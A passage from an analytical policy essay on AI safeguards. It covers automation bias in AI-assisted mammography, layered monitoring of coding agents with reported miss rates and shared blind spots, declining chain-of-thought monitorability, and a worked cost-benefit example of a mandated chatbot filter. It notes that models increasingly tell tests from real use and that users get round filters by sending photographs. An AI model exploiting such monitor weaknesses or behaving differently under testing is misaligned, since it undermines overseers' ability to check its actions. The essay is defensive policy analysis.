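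The two periods were not randomly assigned, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, it matters little while the software is running well but a great deal for a rule like Article 14, which depends on a person noticing when the software is wrong and managing without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a much larger Swedish trial of radiologists working with AI. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and then one radiologist read most of the scans while two read those with the highest scores. Screening caught 80.5 percent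 of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and false alarms were no more common with AI. In the interim results, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI support.

The percentages count all cancers that doctors found at screening or before the next one was due. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Another 82 came to light later in the AI group, and 93 in the other group. AI screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and chance could explain that smaller difference. Doctors may have caught some of the extra cancers years early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to do harm. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die.

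Cancer is rare in screening, so rarity alone cannot explain why radiologists did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Radiologists are specialists whose job is to read scans, while a programmer sees a permission request as an interruption. The software also reduced the radiologists' reading and sent a second radiologist the scans that needed one. The trial measured how radiologists and software performed together, so its result includes the effect of any automation bias, just as crash studies include the effect of bolder driving. It did not measure how those radiologists would perform if the software broke down, which was the question studied in Poland.

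### How automated monitors work

An automated monitor is usually an AI model that reads an agent's actions, or the reasoning the agent writes out before acting, and flags or blocks what looks wrong. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company uses on its own agents. The first layer consists of probes, which read signals inside the model, as they do in the misuse filters. A model then reviews the agent's work, another agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond.

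Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that it was using a model to monitor 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that more serious cases were sent to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1 percent came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so its risk could be higher or lower than average. A 30-minute delay is short enough for an investigation, but a monitor can prevent a deletion only if it acts before the command runs.

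Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks some of an agent's actions before they run. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, since neither is likely to do lasting damage. Other actions go to a fast classifier that Anthropic has set to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

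| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slow check removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to, so better detection of dangerous commands would not fix the problem. For instance, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

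A false alarm does little harm here. The agent gets a refusal and usually finds another way, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If, hypothetically, five in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the monitor would correctly block about four and wrongly block about 40. That ratio is tolerable when the agent can retry, though it would be unacceptable for alerts to parents. The monitor also needs little extra computing, and Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for it in August 2026.

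In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Many other monitoring techniques lack even these figures. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood".

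Users can offset the benefit of this safeguard by giving agents more to do. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so replacing the testers with the classifier cuts the harm from each task by 87 percent. Total harm would still rise if agents attempted more than eight times as many dangerous commands. A developer who used to watch one agent for eight hours a day might now leave ten running day and night, which is 30 times as many agent hours. The developer also gets far more work done, and a government might reasonably accept some extra harm in return, but it should not assume that total harm has fallen because harm per task has.

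### When two layers are better than one

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, together they miss only 1 percent (0.10 × 0.10), provided their mistakes are independent. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that engineers who multiply small failure rates in this way, often relying on the manufacturer's word, get a false sense of control.

Suppose that neither monitor can recognise a certain kind of danger, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each still misses 10 percent overall.

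| Share of dangerous actions that neither monitor can recognise | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three such monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the monitors share a blind spot of 5 percent, the second removes about half of the remaining harm and the third removes almost none. A company would gain very little from adding more monitors after that.

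Anthropic's experiment allows a direct check of independence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The company published the totals and the disagreements, which are enough to calculate the remaining figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

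If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6 percent) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused six, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

The order in which a company adds the layers therefore changes how much each appears to help. Adding the classifier to human review cuts misses from 910 to 110, while adding human review to the classifier cuts them only from 116 to 110, an engineering effect of about 5 percent with a break-even offset of 5.5 percent. If reviewers behaved like these testers, a law requiring human approval on top of such a monitor would add almost no protection. Specialists with time to think should do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to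 live systems.

The testers did not know about the classifier, so the table doesn't measure the effect of complacency. Under Hedlund's conditions, reviewers are likely to become less careful, because they know the monitor is there, save time by checking less, and usually have nobody watching how carefully they read. Suppose a careful person misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, and an employer adds software that misses 40 percent. If the person stays careful, the two together miss 4 percent. If the person relaxes and misses 25 percent, the two together miss 10 percent, which is no better than the careful person alone. If the person misses more than 25 percent, more dangerous actions get through than before the software was added. Software that misses only 10 percent can't make the total worse, because even if the person stopped looking, the total would still be 10 percent.

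Companies can make layers more independent by giving them different information. One monitor might read the agent's actions and another its written reasoning, because either can look harmless when the other reveals a problem. Two copies of the same model will tend to overlook the same things. Article 14 applies this idea to biometric matches by requiring two people to verify each match "separately". But if both see the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score from the software, they may well make the same mistake.

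### Monitors that lose their effect

A monitor's performance depends on the AI model it watches, so unlike a seat belt, it may protect people less well next year. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended reading models' written reasoning as a promising but imperfect safeguard, and warned that this opportunity might easily be lost. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

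Developers' own choices are part of why a model's written reasoning can become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better basic training and some design changes let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. A law that required companies to read written reasoning could therefore protect people less each year, even if companies complied fully.

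The carelessness a monitor encourages may also outlast its benefit. Suppose a new monitor removes 80 percent of harm, and people respond by doubling the risks they take with agents. Remaining harm is 40 percent of the original (0.20 × 2), so the mandate looks like a success. If the monitor later removes only 50 percent of harm because the models have changed, and people keep their new habits, harm returns to its original level. If it removes only 40 percent, harm is a fifth higher than if the monitor had never existed. Users could not easily notice the change, because the product would still carry the same assurance.

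A fixed rule can also block a better safeguard. If a government had required a person to approve every command, that rule would now make it harder to replace a check that caught 14 percent of dangerous commands with one that caught 89 percent. Article 14 avoids this problem because it requires that people can intervene but does not make them approve each step. Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people unprotected.

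A legislature can reduce the problem for monitors by requiring a result and having it measured again whenever the model changes. An independent tester could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in an agent's work, as Anthropic did, and record how many the software and the reviewers catch together. The planted cases would need to be rare, or reviewers would be more alert during the test than in ordinary work. A developer whose new model made an existing monitor less effective would have to improve the monitor, limit what the model may do, or show that another safeguard makes up the difference. This costs more than checking that a company has a stop button and a trained employee. The European standards for Article 14 are unfinished, so their drafters still have time to include such a test before December 2027.

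## How to decide on a mandate, with a worked example

Testing a monitor on planted dangers can show how many of them it catches. Before requiring any AI safeguard, a legislature also has to estimate what would happen without the law, how people will respond to the safeguard and whom it might injure. The example is again the chatbot filter for advice on home repairs and cleaning chemicals, and all its figures are invented.

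### From the baseline to the net effect

The legislature should start by choosing a harm that hospitals can count, such as serious injuries, because a large fall in bad answers may prevent few injuries. The count should include people who never used the chatbot, such as a child who breathes the fumes. Suppose that 2,500 people a year would be seriously injured if no chatbot had the filter, and that companies serving 60 percent of users will install it anyway. The other chatbots account for 1,000 of these injuries, and the law can affect only those. If voluntary adoption reaches 80 percent in two years, that number will fall to 500, and the law will prevent half as many injuries.

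To estimate the engineering effect, researchers take 200 past injuries and run the conversations behind them through the filter, which blocks the harmful answer in 60 cases, or 30 percent. With a sample of 200, the true figure could be anywhere from about 24 to 36 percent from sampling error alone, and bias in the sample could mean it is much lower. People who report an injury may have asked unusually direct questions, which a filter recognises most easily, so the figure for all injuries might be only 10 percent. Laboratory tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss dangers that appear later. The legislature should therefore do the whole calculation twice, once with its best estimate and once with a low one.

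Overreliance is harder to measure in advance, but researchers can sometimes calculate the most harm it could add. Suppose that half of users read the label on the bottle, and that those who don't are three times as likely to get hurt. In a small trial, a notice about the filter cuts label-reading to 35 percent. If the risk to someone who reads the label is 1, the average risk rises from 2.0 to 2.3, an increase of 15 percent. If nobody read the label, the average would rise to 3.0, so this kind of overreliance can increase risk by at most 50 percent. Users might also attempt riskier repairs, which the trial should measure separately.

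The filter also blocks some first-aid advice, and this causes 20 serious injuries a year.

| Serious injuries a year | If the filter prevents 30% | If the filter prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the engineering effect | 700 | 900 |
| After 15% overreliance | 805 | 1,035 |
| With the 20 injuries the filter causes | 825 | 1,055 |
| Net effect | 175 fewer | 55 more |

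By the offset formula, overreliance would have to reach 40 percent to cancel the stronger filter's benefit, with label-reading falling from 50 to 10 percent. It would cancel the weaker filter's benefit at only about 9 percent, with label-reading falling from 50 to 41 percent.

The legislature then has to find out who bears the remaining harm. The filter cannot read photographs, so with 15 percent overreliance, injuries that follow questions with photographs rise from 100 to 115. Injuries from typed questions fall from 900 to 710, including those caused by blocked first aid. Total injuries fall by 175, but that figure alone does not show the 15 additional injuries in the photograph group, just as the total for air bags did not show the children they killed.

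### Putting a price on injuries and refusals

To compare injuries with costs, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which prices small reductions in risk rather than a particular person's life. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, explains that it comes from what people pay for such reductions. If each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, but Sunstein concedes that workers often cannot know how dangerous a job is.

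*Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* counts a serious injury as about 8 percent of a death, or about $1.15 million today. Preventing 175 such injuries is worth about $201 million a year.

The filter costs companies $30 million a year to run. It also wrongly refuses 20 million of the 2 billion harmless questions that users ask, and each refusal wastes about three minutes of someone's time, worth roughly $1. The total cost is $50 million and the net benefit is $151 million. The net benefit would fall to zero if wrong refusals rose from 1 to about 8.5 percent of harmless questions. Even if the average refusal costs only $1, a few people can bear a heavy burden, such as a professional cleaner whom the filter refuses all day, so the legislature should also ask for refusal rates by occupation.

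These results depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. At the $3.75 million that NHTSA used for stability control in 2007, preventing the same 175 injuries would be worth only $53 million, barely more than the filter costs. Inflation explains only part of the difference between that value of a life and the one used here.

### American practice on uncertain benefits

When an agency can't estimate a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit must be to cover the costs. At a cost of $50 million, the filter has to prevent about 44 serious injuries a year, net of the harm it causes. With 15 percent overreliance, that requires an engineering effect of about 19 percent. An effect of about 15 percent would only keep the filter from increasing injuries.

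The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration used this method for a 2015 rule on food safety. Because outbreaks of food poisoning are sporadic, the agency calculated how much illness the rule would have to prevent instead of estimating how much it would prevent.

Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the White House from 2009 to 2012, suggests three ways to keep such calculations from becoming guesswork. An agency can look for upper and lower bounds, like the 50 percent limit on overreliance from unread labels. It can compare the benefit with one that already has an accepted value. If it can do neither, it can state which facts are missing and what they would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile. For the filter, it might state that the engineering effect must be at least 19 percent and overreliance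 no more than 15 percent. Later data can then show whether these conditions are met.

Agencies sometimes issue mandates despite an unfavourable cost-benefit analysis. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although Sunstein calculates that on most reasonable assumptions the measured costs exceeded the measured benefits by at least $200 million. The department pointed out that many victims were very young children, some of them run over by their own parents, and that cameras also make parking easier. These benefits are real, but unless an agency considers whether they could plausibly be worth $200 million, it can use them to justify almost any mandate.

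American courts expect agencies to attempt an estimate. The Regulatory Review cites a case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission said it had no reliable basis for determining what a mutual fund rule would cost. The court told it to make its best estimate and, if necessary, to "hazard a guess". Agencies quantify costs far more often than benefits. One study of education rules found that 71 percent of the analyses gave a dollar figure for costs and 4 percent gave one for benefits.

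Federal policy has recently moved further in that direction. The executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating existing costs. It also restored the 2003 version of the White House's guidance on regulatory analysis. An agency that wanted to require the filter would therefore have to find savings elsewhere, even though the filter's benefits are four times its costs. The order makes exceptions where a law requires otherwise, and it does not bind Congress or the states, which have passed most American rules on AI.

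In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further and decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). A regulator that treated the filter this way would count $50 million in costs and assign no dollar value to the benefits.

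Agencies have also disagreed about how to value children's lives. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but it returned to a single value in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* explains. For a safeguard that mainly protects children, such as a parental alert in a chatbot, that change alone would halve the estimated benefit.

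### Workarounds and weaker measures

The calculation assumes that the filter keeps working as well as it did in the tests. The legislature should next ask whether anyone has a reason to get around it. Few people want to make a dangerous mixture, but some will tire of refusals and discover that they can get an answer by sending a photograph of the bottle. If a fifth of typed questions moved to photographs, the engineering effect would fall from 30 to 24 percent, and the filter would prevent about 106 injuries instead of 175. If half moved, almost none of the benefit would remain. Impatient users can therefore do much of the damage that deliberate attackers do to a misuse filter. For a safeguard that does face attackers, the low estimate should come from skilled testers trying to get around it instead of a random sample of requests.

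A mandate also has to do better than the alternatives. Suppose a published safety rating would persuade companies serving half of the remaining users to install the filter. The rating would prevent about 88 injuries, so the mandate would prevent only about 87 more. A voluntary commitment might reach more users, but companies would probably set a low standard, as carmakers did for automatic braking. Disclosure helps people who compare products before choosing one, but few people do that before asking a household question such as how to unblock a sink.

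An injured user can sue a company that ignores ratings, but has to show that the filter would have blocked the answer, which usually requires the company's own records. If the legislature gave injured people a right to those records, liability would become a much stronger alternative to a mandate. It would still work badly for the child who breathes the fumes, because the child's family may never learn what the neighbour asked a chatbot.

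A mandate has an advantage over ratings because a compulsory filter can run without a badge, whereas a rating works only if people notice it. If leaving off the badge cut overreliance from 15 to 5 percent, the stronger filter would prevent 245 injuries, and even the weaker one would prevent 35.

### How much evidence to demand

The two columns of the table differ by 230 injuries a year, and the legislature has to act before it knows which is right. If only injuries mattered, it should require the filter if the higher estimate has more than a 24 percent chance of being right. At 24 percent, the expected gain (0.24 × 175) equals the expected loss (0.76 × 55). The filter also costs $50 million, which is equivalent to about 44 serious injuries, and including that cost raises the threshold to 43 percent.

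Both thresholds assume that the legislature can undo a mistake by repealing the law. But people who have stopped reading labels may not start again once the filter is gone. If they remained 15 percent more careless for a year after repeal, 150 more people would be injured. If the legislature reviews the mandate after two years, the risk of these injuries raises the threshold to about 57 percent. A legislature that thinks the two estimates are equally likely should then wait, if waiting will show which one is right.

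Waiting for better evidence helps only if someone is collecting it, and often nobody is. If the legislature waits two years and the filter works, 350 people will suffer injuries that it would have prevented, and the legislature will have learned nothing from the delay unless somebody runs a trial in that time. NHTSA had a better reason to wait on antilock brakes, because crash records were accumulating in the meantime.

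Waiting is better when a safeguard could plausibly do more harm than good, when a trial can settle the question soon, and when habits formed under the mandate would outlast it. Mandatory alerts to parents fit this description fairly well. A provisional mandate is better when the safeguard is cheap, is easy to remove, and does little damage if it raises a false alarm, as with a helpline number. It is also better when the harm is catastrophic and waiting won't produce field data, but then the legislature has to rely on demanding tests by independent experts.

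European Commission guidance from 2000 on the precautionary principle is more favourable to provisional mandates than American practice. It permits action against a potentially serious risk before scientists have settled how large the risk is. Regulators must still weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, keep the measure proportionate, and revise it as evidence arrives. They may also decide who has to produce that evidence, and for the filter the obvious candidates are the chatbot companies, which hold the conversations. If regulators had to produce all the evidence themselves, a company could avoid a mandate by collecting no data.

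Officials have more reason to fear blame for requiring the filter than for waiting too long. Even if the filter works well overall, about 40 people will be injured over two years after it blocks first-aid advice, and each refusal will be on record. If officials wrongly wait, hardly any of the 350 injured people will ever know that a filter would have helped. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore wait too long, which is one reason to write down the threshold before anyone knows who the victims are.

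### Measuring the effect of an AI safeguard

The strongest way to measure the filter's net effect is to introduce it in stages and choose at random who gets it first. Suppose that, without the filter, about 500 of the 1,000 injuries would happen to users who get it in the first year and about 500 to users who get it in the second. In the first group, the filter would cut injuries to about 410 if the higher estimate is right, or raise them to about 530 if the lower one is. Chance rarely produces a gap of more than about 60 between two groups of this size, so one year would usually be enough to tell a good filter from a bad one.

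The result depends on finding the injuries. If researchers learned about only one in ten, they would be comparing 50 injuries with 41 or 53, and chance can easily produce a gap of nearly 20. Better hospital records could therefore help more than a larger trial. An emergency department could ask patients with burns or poisoning whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, much as police record whether a driver wore a seat belt.

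The lottery can assign the filter to individual accounts or whole regions. Assigning it by account gives a more precise estimate, but users without the filter may hear about it and become careless too. Injuries would then rise in both groups, and comparing them would miss some of the harm. Assigning it by region captures more of this effect, but the estimate is less precise because there are fewer regions and they differ in many ways. A legislature worried mainly about overreliance should prefer regions.

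NHTSA phased in stability control, but manufacturers chose which models got it first. AI companies would probably start with the customers or products that suit them best, so the law should set a lottery to decide which get the filter first. Chatbots with and without the filter can be compared only during the phase-in, before every chatbot has it.

If there is no lottery, researchers can compare similar products, as they did with the 1991 and 1992 Chevrolet Cavaliers. AI companies make this difficult when they release a new filter and a new model on the same day, because nobody can separate their effects. A law could require companies to keep the model unchanged for some weeks before and after they add the filter. Researchers could also use the ratio method from the crash studies. They would divide injuries from repair and cleaning advice by injuries from advice the filter doesn't cover,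 such as exercise plans, and see whether the ratio falls. As with cars, the comparison fails if the filter also makes people careless about exercise.

Incident reports reveal failures quickly, but they are a poor measure of a safeguard's net effect. A company can report that its filter missed a question about bleach, but it can't identify an injury that happened because the filter led someone to stop reading labels, since that injury looks like any other. To interpret a rise in reports, a regulator also needs to know how many people used the product.

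American experience with cyberattacks suggests that even a simple reporting duty takes years to put into effect. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. The requirements had still not taken effect in June 2026, and companies were complaining of overlapping duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). Critics also feared that a broad definition would flood the federal cybersecurity agency with minor reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A law on chatbots could avoid many of these problems by requiring reports only for injuries that needed hospital treatment, on one form for every regulator.

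Access to logs lets researchers connect an injury to what the chatbot did. With the patient's consent, a hospital could send the company a time and an account, and the company could reply with the model version, whether the filter was on and whether it blocked anything. Researchers would need the text of the conversation in only a small sample of cases. Companies should not choose that sample, and an independent auditor should be able to check that the logs are complete. People who refuse consent may differ from those who agree, which is another reason to keep the request small.

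### Withholding a safeguard for the sake of a comparison

A staggered start leaves some people without protection for a time. In the lottery above, the delay would mean about 88 more injuries in the second group if the filter works, and about 28 fewer if it does harm. The delay can be justified while informed people disagree about which will happen. Researchers should agree in advance on a result that would end the trial early, and everyone should get the filter as soon as it proves useful.

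The justification is much weaker for safeguards that already have good evidence or little downside. Nobody should withhold a helpline number from suicidal users to measure its value, though a company can still try an improved version on some of them first. Children cannot consent for themselves, so a trial involving them would need a parent's permission and review by an independent ethics committee. But asking for permission might alert a parent to something the child had good reason to hide.

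A comparison group without misuse filters is rarely acceptable, because the possible victims of an attack have no say in whether the attacker's account has a filter. Attackers would also move to the unfiltered accounts, so the comparison would exaggerate what a filter achieves when every account has one. Researchers can instead run a new filter silently alongside the old one and compare what each would have blocked. This measures errors without removing protection, but it doesn't measure how users or attackers would respond to the new filter.

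Even an ethical trial has practical problems. Users may open a second account or switch to another chatbot. Telling people in the comparison group that they have no filter may make them more careful than usual, but concealing it may be dishonest. The best compromise is to tell everyone that the filter is arriving in stages and that no chatbot's advice replaces the label. That message might reduce overreliance in both groups, so the trial would measure the filter together with the message, and the law should require both.

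### Clauses that limit the damage of a mistake

A legislature that goes ahead under uncertainty can write the law so that a wrong estimate does less harm. It can start by requiring a result and leaving the design to the companies. For the filter, the rule might set a minimum share of dangerous answers that a product must block and a maximum share of harmless questions it may refuse, measured on new questions each year. NHTSA doubted that even a battery of tests would be enough for its stability control rule, so it also defined the equipment. A definition is riskier for AI because a better kind of filter may appear within months, so any definition should let a company use an alternative that it can show works at least as well.

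Warnings should appear when the safeguard is about to fail. For example, a message beneath an uploaded photograph could say that the filter cannot check pictures. That would reach the people in danger, whereas a general notice that the chatbot has a filter encourages overreliance. If the message prevented the extra carelessness among users who send photographs, it would avoid 15 injuries a year. Companies should report weaknesses in misuse filters to the regulator confidentially, because a public warning would help attackers.

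Exemptions can protect people whom the safeguard makes worse off. Letting all first-aid questions through would avoid the 20 injuries the filter causes, but a user could get past the filter by pretending to have a burn. Each percentage point of engineering effect prevents about 11.5 injuries, so the exemption is worthwhile if it lowers that effect by less than about 1.7 points. The regulator can test this before the law takes effect. Where no exemption works, the group needs another remedy, as children did with air bags, which could have been made gentler.

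Companies should regularly publish how many dangerous answers got through, how many harmless questions they refused, how many injuries they learned of, and how many users they had. The counts should cover the groups the legislature identified in advance as likely to be worse off. An independent body should check the counts, because otherwise the company that looks hardest for failures will appear to have the most dangerous product.

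A law should also set a date for its own review, which NHTSA failed to do when it put off requiring antilock brakes. The filter law could expire after three years unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters would have to make the case for keeping it. If it instead stayed in force until repealed, its opponents would have to make the case for ending it, and under the State Farm decision a federal agency withdrawing a similar rule would have to justify the withdrawal with evidence. Expiry suits the filter because the lower estimate implies real harm. It would suit a misuse filter poorly, because years without an attack would make that filter look unnecessary even if it had prevented attacks.

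Whichever default it chooses, the legislature should state in advance what would change its mind. It could, for example, drop the filter if the engineering effect is below 15 percent, and loosen or redesign it if the effect is between 15 and 19 percent. A major new model should trigger an early test.

Finally, the law can compensate people injured by the mandated safeguard. The United States already taxes each vaccine dose to fund compensation for vaccine injuries. Paying about $1.15 million for each of the 20 injuries from blocked first-aid advice would cost $23 million a year, or roughly one cent per question. Logs would make these claims fairly easy to check. Companies should pay at least part of the compensation, so that they have a reason to keep reducing how much first-aid advice they block.

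Compensation cannot reach everyone. Overreliance adds 105 injuries a year even when the filter works well, but nobody can tell which of the 805 people hurt would have read the label without the filter. Regulators can do more for people injured through overreliance by reducing it than by offering money, and they can use the same logs to check whether it has fallen.
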